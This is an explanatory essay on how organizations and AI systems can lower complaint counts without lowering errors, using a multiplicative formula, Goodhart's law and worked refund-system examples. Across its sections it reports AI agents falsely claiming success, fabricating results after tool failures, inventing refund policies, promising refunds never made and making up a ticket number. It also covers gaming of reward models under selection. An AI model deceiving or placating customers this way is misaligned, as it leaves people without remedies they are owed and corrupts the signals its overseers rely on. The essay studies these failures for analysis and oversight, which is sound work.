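# How a System Can Reduce Complaints Without Reducing Errors

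## The steps between an error and a complaint

A complaint rate is the number of complaints an organization records, divided by the number of decisions it makes or people it serves. Hospitals, police forces, benefit offices and companies that run AI systems can all track one. An error leads to a complaint only if somebody notices it, blames the organization for it and takes the trouble to object. A falling complaint rate sometimes means fewer errors, but an organization can also lower the rate by making any of these steps less likely, even if it makes as many errors as before, or more.

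An error here means a decision or output that is wrong by the standard the system ought to meet, whether or not anyone notices. Examples are an office refusing a benefit that the rules entitle an applicant to, and a chatbot confidently giving the wrong dose. A complaint is an objection that an affected person makes through a channel where somebody counts it. This includes appeals and negative ratings, but not grumbling to a neighbor.

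### Why organizations count complaints

An audit finds errors by checking a sample of decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. Audits are expensive, and where errors are rare, most of the effort goes into checking decisions that were correct. Complaints direct checkers to the cases most worth examining, and the public does this work unpaid. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models public agencies that rely on complaints in this way. Superiors rarely pay officials by results. They control them by investigating particular cases, usually after a complaint, since the person affected often knows whether the decision was right.

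Complaints can also reveal errors that nobody inside the organization would have looked for. *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland* coded 641 complaints from 16 hospitals to find what health researchers call "blind spots", parts of a patient's care that staff find hard to observe. Users exposed a fault in ChatGPT in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its default model. They posted conversations in which it validated conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem beforehand, and it withdrew the update about a week later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) use the episode to argue for formal channels through which people can report bad experiences with AI. They add that this case was lucky because the fault was widespread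 and made for funny or alarming posts, whereas a failure that affects a small group of users and that nobody would post about might never surface.

Some errors draw no complaint however good the channel is. Prendergast points out that people do not report mistakes in their own favor. A guilty suspect whom the police let go, for example, has no reason to mention it. Nobody complains if doing so is too hard. But if complaining is almost effortless, everyone an official turns down will complain, rightly or wrongly, and a superior cannot tell from the complaints which refusals were errors. So a complaint procedure that takes some effort is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

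### Naming, blaming, claiming

The best-known account of how a wrong becomes a complaint comes from the sociology of law. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), Felstiner, Abel and Sarat thought their field paid too much attention to courts and officials and too little to what happens before a case reaches them. They described three earlier steps: naming, blaming and claiming.

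Naming is when a person tells herself that an experience has injured her. Many injured people never do this. In one of the article's hypothetical cases, 30 percent of a group exposed to radiation develops cancer but only 10 percent of the group knows it, so two thirds of the injured cannot complain, even if complaining is easy. In a real case, asbestosis, shipyard workers assumed that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath, and the disease became a basis for compensation only when they came to see their breathing as a problem.

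Blaming turns the injury into a grievance, as the person decides that somebody is at fault and believes something might be done about it. Anger at the weather is not a grievance in this sense, and people who blame themselves are less likely to voice one. In the last step, claiming, the person takes the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asks for a remedy.

Felstiner and colleagues wrote that most injuries drop out early in this sequence, and they suspected that naming mattered more than any later decision. They added that a failure to notice an injury may be "externally manipulated", and they wanted researchers to examine what those responsible for the radiation had done with the information. In a footnote, they warned that litigation rates, like crime rates, can be "produced".

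Claiming is the easiest of the three steps to measure. *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (Miller and Sarat, 1981) used a telephone survey of about 5,000 American households, conducted in January 1980. The survey asked about 33 kinds of problem over the previous three years and screened out most of those worth less than $1,000. About 42 percent of households reported a grievance. Of the grievances that were over by the time of the interview, 71.8 percent had led to a claim. The rate was 87.3 percent for consumer problems and 29.4 percent for discrimination. At those rates, if an agency received equal numbers of consumer and discrimination claims, there would have been about three discrimination grievances for every consumer grievance.

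A claiming rate of 72 percent seems inconsistent with the view that most injuries never lead to a claim. The rate is probably high because the survey began with fairly large grievances, which left out injuries that people had not named or had not blamed on anyone. A survey that relies on people to report their problems cannot count the ones they failed to notice. Thirty years later, Kritzer (2011) reviewed the research in *The antecedents of disputes* and still found little empirical work on how people come to assign blame.

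Kritzer also collected the reasons people give for not complaining. Commonly, they thought nothing could be done, did not want the hassle, had already left the job or changed provider, feared the consequences, or did not know whom to complain to. These reasons have little to do with how bad the error was. Kritzer warns that the order of the steps is a simplification. Someone may decide to seek compensation before deciding whom to blame, and people sometimes complain without asking for a remedy, as a further 26.6 percent of those with discrimination grievances had done in Miller and Sarat's survey.

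### From steps to a formula

Written as arithmetic, the sequence makes the number of complaints a product:

C = N × e × n × g × f

N is the number of decisions, and the error rate, e, is the share of decisions that are errors. The noticing rate, n, is the share of errors that the affected person notices. The grievance rate, g, is the share of noticed errors that the person holds against the system and thinks deserve a remedy. The filing rate, f, is the share of grievances that become recorded complaints. Naming, blaming and claiming correspond roughly to n, g and f, except that f also depends on whether the system records the claim. A clerk who listens to a claim but never logs it lowers f, as does a claimant who gives up.

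Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 5 percent of them wrong. People notice 60 percent of the 500 errors, blame the office for half of those, and file complaints about a fifth of the resulting grievances, so the office records 30 complaints. Halving the error rate would reduce that to 15, but halving the filing rate, for example by replacing an online form with a telephone queue, would do the same without preventing any errors. Even if errors doubled to 1,000, complaints would still fall to 15 if the filing rate dropped from 20 percent to 5 percent.

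Some complaints concern decisions that were right. If u is the share of correct decisions that draw a complaint anyway, the full count is

C = N × [e × n × g × f + (1 − e) × u]

With u at 0.2 percent, the benefits office receives another 19 complaints about its 9,500 correct decisions, for a total of 49. Halving the error rate now reduces the total by only about 30 percent, because the number of unfounded complaints barely changes. An organization may legitimately want to reduce u, which makes a drop in complaints even harder to interpret. The rate u is also hard to observe. Investigators reject many healthcare complaints, but a rejected complaint is not necessarily unfounded. *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway*, a study of complaints about general practice, treats the verdict as irrelevant to improving care, because the fact that the patient saw a need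 to complain is itself useful.

The complaint rate therefore tracks the error rate only while n, g, f and u stay constant, and they can change without anyone intending it. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman who said on a Chicago television program that she had won damages from the police for strip-searching her over a routine traffic citation. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. Their experiences were already in the past, but their readiness to speak about them had changed. Miller and Sarat suspected that something similar was happening with discrimination across the country. Public awareness had probably increased the number of grievances and may also have made discrimination less common, so grievances could have been rising while discrimination declined. They had no data over time to check this.

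Complaint data can still be useful. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what an analyst can infer about harm to particular groups without knowing exactly how people report. It relies on the report-to-incidence ratio, which is the probability that a person files a report divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. Leaving unfounded complaints aside, this is n × g × f, or 6 percent in the benefits office. Suppose a group's share of the reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most 1.25 times the average. Then its members suffer the harm at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average person. On real data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the data originally used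 to identify them.

The cap of 1.25 has to come from a source other than the reports, since reports alone do not show how readily a group reports. The test can also indicate harm but cannot rule it out. If an organization discouraged the harmed group from reporting, the group's share of the reports would shrink, and the test might raise no flag however great the harm.

### When the count becomes a target

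An organization has little reason to interfere with n, g or f when nothing depends on its complaint figure. That changes once budgets, promotions or the choice of which model version to release to the public depend on it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, but the idea applies to any proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that people use in place of their actual goal. When people are under pressure to improve a proxy, its link with the goal tends to weaken.

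The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used complaints as an example in *What failure looks like* (2019), an early statement of the problem for AI. He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for goals that are harder to measure, such as helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for her. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal because it makes trial and error far more powerful. He also contrasts reducing reported crimes with actually preventing crime.

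Christiano predicts that complaints about law enforcement will fall and people will report feeling more secure, but that the reasons for these improvements will change. Eventually the figures will look good because law enforcement creates a false sense of security, hides information about its failures, suppresses complaints, and coerces and manipulates citizens. In the formula, hiding failures lowers n, manipulation can lower g, and suppression lowers f, but none of these actions lowers e. Christiano expects people to notice such problems and fix the proxies for a while, until the systems become too complex for unaided human reasoning and fixing the proxies also depends on optimizing something easy to measure.

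Christiano's post makes this forecast without data or a date for the change, and he says that none of its concerns are novel. The warning that rates can be "produced" was by then almost forty years old. He does give a reason to expect the problem to grow, which is that a search through a huge number of possible strategies is more likely to find ones that reduce complaints without reducing errors.

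A system or institution can reduce complaints without reducing errors in four ways. It can hide errors, so that fewer of the people affected notice them. It can add friction, which is any time, effort, cost, confusion or risk involved in getting a grievance recorded as a complaint. It can placate or persuade people, so that those who notice an error no longer hold it against the system or no longer want a remedy. Or it can shift toward less demanding users, serving more people who seldom complain and fewer who often do, which lowers the complaint rate without changing any individual's behavior.

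## Four ways to lower complaints while errors stay the same

Suppose a large retailer's AI system makes 100,000 decisions a year on refund requests, and 5 percent of them are wrong. Sometimes the system refuses a refund that the store's policy allows, and sometimes it tells a customer that a payment is on its way when it has sent nothing. Customers notice 40 percent of these 5,000 errors, or 2,000. For half of those, they blame the retailer and want something done, which makes 1,000 grievances. They file complaints about a fifth of the grievances, so the retailer records 200 complaints.

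Suppose also that the customers form two equal-sized groups. Both groups encounter, notice, and resent errors at the same rates, but one files complaints for 30 percent of its grievances and the other for 10 percent. The first group therefore files 150 of the 200 complaints. Any one of the following changes would cut the total to 100.

| Change | Errors | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 200 |
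| Halve the error rate, to 2.5 percent | 2,500 | 100 |
| Halve the noticing rate, to 20 percent | 5,000 | 100 |
| Halve the grievance rate, to 25 percent | 5,000 | 100 |
| Halve the filing rate, to 10 percent | 5,000 | 100 |
| Make all 100,000 decisions for the group that files less | 5,000 | 100 |
| Let every error fall on the group that files less | 5,000 | 100 |

Only the first change prevents any errors, but each of the others resembles something decent organizations do anyway. Such organizations explain their decisions, compensate people, ask for evidence and send customers to the right department.

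### Hiding errors

A system can lower the noticing rate by reporting success when it has failed. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software, do this often. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the company's database at the end to see whether the agent did the job. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 45 percent of the failures on airline tasks and 47 percent on retail tasks, the agent closed by claiming that it had finished, which Advani calls false success. One agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to his card, but the database had no record of it.

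On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, only 3 percent of failures ended this way. This fits the idea that agents bluff less when the other party can check. But the telecom tasks may differ from the others in other ways too, and Advani wants to see more such settings before attributing the low rate to checking.

When a system falsely reports that a refund succeeded, the customer may still notice later that it is missing from a bank statement. If the sum is small, a delay of a few weeks may be enough for the customer to forget about it.

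Agents also make up results when one of their tools breaks. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that between 6 and 26 percent of runs with a broken tool ended in a confident fabrication. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated in up to 38 percent of runs when a tool returned partial data, but mostly admitted that they had failed when the tool returned a flat refusal. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure. None of the nine prompts audited for the paper told the agent what to do when a tool failed. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers to about a tenth.

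*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this result holds generally, and so that much of this hiding is carelessness a developer could quickly fix. The study gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and mismatched sources. The agents typically guessed results, swapped in other sources or fabricated files without telling the user, and changes to the prompt helped only a little. The two findings may be compatible, since a sentence that gives an agent a way to report one specific failure is easier to follow than a general request for candor. Training can also make the problem worse. An experiment with a booking assistant found that rewarding a model for user approval can teach it to report bookings it never made.

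A system can hide an error without saying anything false. "We have processed your request" is true whether the system granted a refund or refused it. A refund system that searches only the last 12 months of orders might tell a customer that it "found no matching purchase" without mentioning the 12-month limit.

Advani calls the alternative honest failure, where the agent says that it could not do the task or hands it to a person. This tends to increase complaints. If the retailer's system reported its failures so clearly that customers noticed 80 percent of errors, complaints would double from 200 to 400. If the retailer also prevented a quarter of its errors in the same year, it would still receive 300 complaints, 50 percent more than before.

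Staying silent about errors can still be reasonable. People don't want a message about every retry, and they stop reading warnings that appear on everything. A system may not need to report a mistake that it corrects before anyone is affected.

A workable test for whether a system hid an error is to compare its records with what it told the customer. If the records contained a fact that would have let the customer recognize an error that still affected them, and the message contradicted or omitted that fact, the system hid the error, whether or not anyone intended it to. If the system was simply mistaken and nothing in its records contradicted the message, it did not hide the error, though the customer may well miss it.

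The comparison has to use the database or the tool's own response, because the conversation alone can mislead a reviewer. Advani gave transcripts to five language models and asked whether the agent had completed the task, phrasing the question in several ways. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of success. A retailer that relied on such a model to check its refund system would miss many of the same errors its customers do.

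### Adding friction

People file fewer complaints when filing is difficult. Customers may face a long menu with no option for disputing a decision, or a chatbot that cannot transfer the case to a person. The deadline for objecting may be 14 days even though refunds take three weeks to arrive. The chatbot may also record a complaint as a general inquiry.

Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports a survey by Citizens Advice, a British charity, on people who had to deal with essential services without access to a human adviser. Of these people, 44 percent had delays in getting their problem resolved, and 14 percent gave up. The charity also found that correcting an energy bill with a meter reading can take less than an hour online but as long as six weeks for someone without reliable internet access. The survey covered many kinds of problems, so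 the 14 percent is not an estimate of lost complaints, but a customer who cannot get through about a wrong bill can hardly complain about it either.

A California law, AB 1609, is meant to limit this kind of friction from January 2027. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, acknowledges that chatbots answer routine questions quickly and cheaply at any hour, but calls the endless loop of automated replies "chatbot purgatory". According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue must connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes, or book a specific time to call back within one business day. A reasonable effort counts as compliance, and only public prosecutors can enforce the law. The California Chamber of Commerce objected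 that a fixed time limit would push staff to end calls faster to reach the next person in the queue. If so, customers would reach a person who has no time to take down their complaint, which is another kind of friction. The time limits also don't cover inquiries by email, web form or voicemail, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*.

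The case for some friction has grown stronger because AI now writes complaints as well as answering them. British public bodies describe an "AI clog" of long, repetitive submissions, and TechRadar's *‘Everyone’s got a free lawyer’* says the effort of writing a complaint used to filter out spurious ones. Marc Harris, the chief operating officer of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British financial firms and their customers, has seen replies of more than 200 pages to a six-page provisional decision. But in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026) also writes that AI helps some vulnerable people, and people who struggle with written English, to explain what happened to them. A rule that made AI-drafted complaints harder to submit would stop these people's complaints as well as the long, repetitive ones. National Law Review's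 *Managing AI Complaints* advises that organizations must handle an AI-drafted complaint like any other, since the use of AI does not show that the complaint lacks merit.

Legal scholars call paperwork and similar burdens "sludge". In *Optimal Sludge?*, Sunstein and Gosset (2020) note that a hurdle in a public program screens out both people who qualify and people who do not, and they argue that much depends on how many of each it screens out. The same reasoning applies to complaints. The retailer's 200 complaints do not include unfounded ones. Suppose customers also complain about 0.2 percent of the 95,000 correct decisions. That adds 190 complaints, for a total of 390, of which about 51 percent are well founded.

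Two hurdles can leave similar numbers of complaints but different proportions of founded ones. The first is a form that asks for the order number and the rule that the customer thinks the system broke. It stops 80 percent of the unfounded complaints and 10 percent of the founded ones, leaving 38 unfounded and 180 founded, or 218 in total. The second is a 40-minute telephone queue that stops half of each kind, leaving 95 unfounded and 100 founded, or 195 in total. The queue's total looks better, but the form raises the share of complaints that are well founded to 83 percent. The queue leaves that share at 51 percent, because people's patience has little to do with whether they are right.

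One test is to take a sample of the grievances the hurdle stopped and decide them on their merits. If most were unfounded and the hurdle stopped few valid ones, it is a filter. If the sample contains valid and unfounded grievances in about the same proportions as before the hurdle was added, the hurdle only reduces the count. In *Sludge and Ordeals*, Sunstein accepts that sludge can serve good purposes, such as giving officials information they need or directing benefits to the people who need them most, but he thinks these defenses are usually much better in principle than in practice. He wants institutions to audit their own sludge routinely.

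The Financial Ombudsman Service recently introduced a hurdle on a large scale, and its figures show how hard it is to apply the test from the outside. Consumers still complain for free, but professional representatives, who bring cases on their behalf, now pay a fee. The Service received about 37,100 cases from representatives between July and September 2024 and 4,300 in the same months of 2025. It says the cases representatives still bring are more likely to succeed. It later reported that representatives had withdrawn or abandoned more than a third of their cases in the year before April 2025 and 19 percent in the nine months after.

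The service continued to uphold around a third of all complaints. If the fee had removed mainly unfounded cases, that share should have risen, unless the mix of cases changed for some other reason. The mix did change, because the financial regulator had paused the handling of complaints about motor finance commission, and those fell from 9,500 to 2,200 over the same period. Complaints from everyone other than representatives rose from 36,600 to 42,000, so some people may have brought cases themselves that a representative would once have brought for them. These totals don't show how many sound cases disappeared.

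Public bodies are now considering word limits and templates for complaints. A template that asks what happened, when, and what the person wants may help people who struggle to explain themselves as much as it restrains complaints written by chatbots. A 300-word limit could shut out complicated cases, where a system probably makes many of its errors. Harris similarly says that automated triage at financial firms may unintentionally filter out complex cases. Refusing to record a complaint that somebody has already made is much harder to justify.

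### Placating and persuading

Confidence tricksters call their victim the "mark". After the trick, one of them sometimes stays with the mark and talks him into accepting his loss, which makes him less likely to go to the police. The mark knows his money is gone and does not get it back, and only his feelings about the loss change. *On Cooling the Mark Out* (Goffman, 1952) uses this practice as a model for how people adapt to failure in ordinary life.

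The retailer's system can prevent a complaint from a customer whose $60 refund it wrongly refused by apologizing warmly, offering a $5 voucher or promising to make things right. The promise costs the retailer nothing if the system never keeps it. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that an AI model running a vending business promised customers refunds and never processed them.

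The system can also tell the customer, confidently and falsely, that the refusal was correct. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that measures how often AI service agents do this. To exclude honest mistakes, the researchers first asked each model a neutral question about whether the customer was entitled to the remedy, and scored only the cases in which it answered correctly. The model then dealt with a simulated customer under private instructions that favored the company's preferred outcome but did not mention lying.

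Across 18 models, the agents made false claims in about a quarter of these cases on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so slightly more than half the time. When the models were explicitly told to deny the entitlement and invent a reason, the average rose to about 69 percent. In seven of the eight areas of business tested, at least 82 percent of the lies, counting both instructed and uninstructed ones, included an invented policy, such as a rule that opened packages do not qualify for a refund. An invented policy is well suited to ending a dispute because a customer who believes it concludes that nobody is at fault.

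An invented policy can hide an error from the customer or persuade the customer to accept it, and the line between the two is blurry. If the customer never suspects that the refusal was wrong, the invented policy has lowered the noticing rate. If the customer suspected an error, asked about it, and believed the answer, it has lowered the grievance rate. The complaint count is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because customers who suspect nothing need the system to volunteer information, while those who ask need it to answer truthfully.

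Many explanations are true, and customers are often wrong about what a company owes them. In 48 of the 112 cases in KnownLieBench, the right answer was to refuse. An agent that explains the rule in such a case and shows the customer how it applies removes a mistaken grievance, which lowers the number of unfounded complaints. A true explanation should seldom lower the grievance rate, which concerns real errors, because the truth about a real error generally gives the customer a better reason to complain. But a customer who learns, for example, that a bank lost the payment after the retailer sent it may reasonably direct the grievance elsewhere.

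Remedies deserve more credit than explanations because they undo harm. Suppose the retailer pays the full refund to half of the 1,000 customers with a grievance as soon as they raise the matter, before anyone logs a complaint. Complaints fall to 100, just as they would if the retailer had bought those 500 people off with vouchers. The system still made 5,000 wrong decisions, but 500 customers now have their money. However, the policy reaches only people who speak up. The 3,000 customers who never noticed an error get nothing unless the retailer seeks them out.

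One test of an explanation or an offer is whether the customer would still consider the matter closed after seeing the full record of the case and the rules that apply to it. If so, the system resolved the grievance. If the customer would object again on learning that the policy didn't exist, or that the voucher was worth a twelfth of the refund, the system only placated them. Some customers would know all this and still take the $5 because they don't want to spend time arguing. These cases pass the test, but the voucher works mostly because complaining is tedious, so the retailer should not take much comfort from them.

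Some Dutch public authorities start with a conversation when someone objects to a decision. *Neutrality and the Dutch Objection Procedure* (2017) describes this "informal proactive approach", in which officials contact the person as soon as possible. The Municipality of Breda's *What happens to your objection?* tells residents that an employee may call them within five working days to discuss the options. A friendly call from an official could talk a resident out of a good case, but two features of the procedure protect against that. The resident has already filed the objection before the call, so the call cannot keep it out of the records. And a resident who still disagrees after the call gets a formal review of the decision by a different employee.

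### Steering toward people who complain less

The retailer could steer by advertising to customers who rarely complain, closing the accounts of those who often do, or dropping the products that attract the most disputes. It could also keep all its customers and change who bears the errors. If the system decides doubtful cases in favor of customers with a history of complaining and is strict with everyone else, errors will move from the first group to the second. None of these methods requires the retailer to mislead, wear out or calm down anyone who has suffered an error.

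There is little direct evidence that AI systems do this, but KnownLieBench shows why it would work. Its simulated customers had different levels of trust in the agent, and the more trusting ones checked its claims less often. Among the 11 models that lied most, customers with low trust caught 72 percent of the lies and customers with high trust caught 32 percent. This gap is partly built in, because the researchers decided how trust would affect checking, and they warn against treating it as an estimate of how real people behave. The more informative result is that the models lied to both groups at about the same rate, in around 38 percent of cases. A system trained on complaint figures could learn to lie more to trusting customers, because they would catch fewer of the lies and so complain less.

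Citizens Advice estimates that at least 14 million people in Britain face some form of digital exclusion. If a company takes objections only through an app, these people will complain less than other customers about the same errors. An algorithm that shifts errors toward them will then appear to be improving, even if it makes just as many errors.

Sorting customers can also help them, since a customer with a complicated claim may do better with a human specialist than with the refund system. Suppose a specialist team makes half as many errors as the system, and the retailer can move only one of its two groups of customers to that team. Moving either group prevents 1,250 errors. But moving the group that files fewer complaints reduces complaints by 25, to 175, while moving the group that files more reduces them by 75, to 125. A retailer that judges itself by complaints will therefore give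 the better service to the group that complains more, even if the other group's cases are harder.

Natasha Jaques, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told KIRO 7 in *A customer service bot said it filed this man’s help ticket* that companies "probably" already run software that detects when a customer is getting too frustrated or is about to cancel, and then brings in a person. She makes clear that she is guessing, but the guess is plausible. Sending help to frustrated people is also sensible up to a point, because frustration is often a sign that the automated system is failing.

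The test for steering therefore has two parts. The first is whether the people affected by the change now suffer fewer errors. Dropping one group of customers, or shifting errors from one group to another, fails this part because the total stays at 5,000. The second is whether the retailer would sort people the same way if nobody counted complaints. Sending complicated claims to specialists passes both parts. Sending likely complainers to specialists passes only the first, because it prevents errors but the retailer wouldn't sort people that way if nobody counted complaints.

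### How the routes combine

Because the factors multiply, small reductions in each can produce a large drop in complaints. Suppose the retailer makes its messages a little vaguer, its apologies a little warmer and its complaint form a little longer, and each change lowers its factor by a fifth. Customers now notice 32 percent of errors, hold 40 percent of those against the retailer and file complaints about 16 percent of the resulting grievances. The retailer records about 102 complaints instead of 200. A reviewer who considered each change separately might approve all three as matters of style.

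A single message can also lower complaints in several of these ways at once. Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes outdoor videos, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to get paid. KIRO 7 reports that he spent days making no progress with the company's support chatbot. When he asked whether it was passing his case on, it said yes, promised a reply from a human and gave him a case number. He later asked whether it had made up the number, and it said that it had and that it had never created a ticket. If that is right, the reply concealed a failure, calmed a customer who was about to push harder and kept his request out of any queue where someone might have counted it. Jaques told the station that tricking a user into being satisfied with a fake ticket number is a "fully valid solution" for a system that optimizes satisfaction.

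The chatbot's confession is weak evidence of why it acted as it did, because a model inclined to tell users what they want to hear may agree with an accusation as readily as it agreed to create a ticket. Whatever the reason, Fisk Bennett waited for a reply to a request that apparently did not exist. The problem was fixed about a month after it began, while the station was interviewing him.

Two methods that look harmless separately can prevent a complaint when they are combined over time. A chatbot that tells a customer "we are looking into this" is mildly placating them, and a 30-day limit on complaints is ordinary friction. But if the chatbot keeps saying this until day 31, the customer loses the right to complain without ever having decided not to.

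The routes can also work against each other. In KnownLieBench, customers who began with more trust in the agent lost more of it, and trust fell most when the agent was caught in a lie. A retailer that hides errors might halve the noticing rate to 20 percent, so that customers notice only 1,000 errors. But if the customers who notice are angry enough to hold 80 percent of these errors against the retailer, and they file complaints about a quarter of the 800 grievances, the retailer will record 200 complaints, as many as before.

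## How the four routes match the four kinds of Goodhart effect

A retailer can end up with a refund system that hides errors because its managers asked developers to make the system's messages vaguer. Or the managers may have tried thirty versions and kept the one with the fewest complaints, without realizing that it was vague about its failures. Customers notice fewer errors in both cases, but the managers would have needed different precautions to prevent each one. A route describes which step between an error and a complaint has changed, but not how the effort to reduce complaints changed it.

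*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) contains the best-known classification of Goodhart effects, which builds on an earlier one by Garrabrant. It describes four effects that can make the relationship between a proxy and a goal collapse when a "regulator", meaning anyone who pursues a goal by optimizing a proxy, relies on it. In a regressional effect, the regulator picks the options with the best proxy scores and so picks partly for noise. In an extremal effect, the scores it picks are so extreme that the usual relationship no longer holds. In a causal effect, the regulator's action to improve the proxy breaks the relationship. In an adversarial effect, another agent with different goals breaks it.

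Regressional and extremal effects require only selection among existing options. A causal effect requires an intervention, and an adversarial effect requires a second agent.

Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss complaints, so the matches between their four effects and the four routes are inferences from their definitions. The nearest precedent is probably *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a blog post about people who judge their own reasoning by how often others agree with them. For the retailer, the regulator is head office, which wants fewer errors and judges its progress by the number of complaints.

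### Choosing the version with the fewest complaints

Manheim and Garrabrant model a regressional effect as a proxy that equals the goal plus random noise. An option with an excellent score probably does well on the goal, but it has probably been lucky too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much of the score to believe. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of an option's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

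real share = variance of the goal / (variance of the goal + variance of the noise)

Suppose head office tries 30 versions of the refund system on 100,000 decisions each, and the average version draws 200 complaints. Chance alone gives such counts a standard deviation of about 14, the square root of 200. Suppose differences in error rates between the versions would also produce a standard deviation of 14 on their own. Half of the variance then comes from errors and half from noise, and the best of the 30 versions will typically draw about 160 complaints. If complaints were exactly proportional to errors, this version would make 4,000 errors instead of the usual 5,000. But on average only half of its advantage comes from fewer errors, so the best estimate is 4,500 errors, and complaints will probably rise to about 180 once the retailer starts using it.

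Head office should still choose this version, since no other has a lower expected error rate. But it would be wrong to announce a 20 percent drop in errors when it can expect only 10 percent. Longer trials would make chance matter much less. With a million decisions for each version, about 91 percent of the measured advantage would be real.

The calculation can also change which version ranks better. Suppose one version had a trial of only 10,000 decisions and drew 10 complaints, a rate of 100 per 100,000. That is far lower than the other version's 160, but in such a short trial only about 9 percent of the advantage is real, so the expected rate is 191, against 180 for the other version.

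*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, recommends this kind of correction, which statisticians call a Bayes estimate. It warns that the correction is only as good as its assumptions. For the retailer, the important assumption is that the noise is just luck.

Suppose instead that the trials are long enough for luck to average out, and that half of the variance comes from lasting differences in how the versions treat customers, such as how warmly they apologize or how often they mention the complaint page. The winning version still has an expected 4,500 errors, but it will draw about 160 complaints in every later trial because its manner does not change. Retesting will seem to confirm the false result, and only an audit would reveal the other 500 errors.

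Manheim and Garrabrant call a factor like the version's manner an "ignored additional cause" because it affects the metric but the regulator has not accounted for it. If the regulator only selects, they class the result as a worse regressional effect, or as an extremal effect if the factor behaves irregularly. So the retailer can take any of the four routes without anyone at head office having thought of that route.

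### When hardly anyone complains

Complaint counts are least informative near zero. Suppose customers complain about 0.2 percent of correct decisions, as in the earlier example of unfounded complaints. The retailer then receives 390 complaints a year, of which 200 concern errors. If it eliminated every error, it would still receive 200 unfounded complaints, so a manager could not reach a target of 100 by preventing errors alone. Above 200, a lower count may mean fewer errors, but a version that gets well below 200 has also changed how people complain or which people it serves.

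Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of extremal effect as a change in regime. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's design limit. They also describe extremal effects that come from an inadequate model, as when a regulator fits a straight line to a relationship that curves beyond the range of the data. A retailer whose complaint counts have always been between 300 and 500 may make this mistake if it assumes that each further drop of 100 complaints reflects the same reduction in errors.

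Extremal effects can appear suddenly as selection becomes stronger. Suppose developers generate 1,000 versions of the refund system, and in one of them the complaint form is broken. That version records no complaints, however many errors it makes. If head office tests ten versions at random and keeps the one with the fewest complaints, it has a 1 percent chance of choosing the broken version. If it tests 500, the chance is 50 percent, and if it tests all 1,000, it is certain to choose the broken version. Among the other 999 versions, the complaint count may be an excellent guide to errors.

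Gao and colleagues observed a similar reversal in language models. A reward model predicts how people would rate an answer. They treated one large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then chose the answers that an imitator scored highest, in one test from as many as 60,000 attempts. As selection became stronger, the true score rose and then fell. Their formula for the true score is d × (α − β × d), where d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's usual ones. The score peaks at d = α / (2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α / β.

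Ordinary noise cannot produce such a fall, because part of each gain in the proxy would still be real. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. Likewise, if audits showed that the versions with the fewest complaints made more errors than average versions, head office could rule out simple luck.

### Rare failures of the complaint channel

The harm that selection does depends on how often complaints and errors diverge by a very large amount. The formula for complaints is useful here, because logarithms turn its product into a sum. Leaving unfounded complaints aside,

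log C = log N + log e + log (n × g × f)

With the number of decisions fixed, a fall in log C is the sum of the falls in log errors and log reporting rate. This has the same form as a model theorists use, M = G + ξ, where M is the proxy, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the two logs are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, a version with a quarter of the usual complaints will typically have half the usual errors and half the usual reporting rate.

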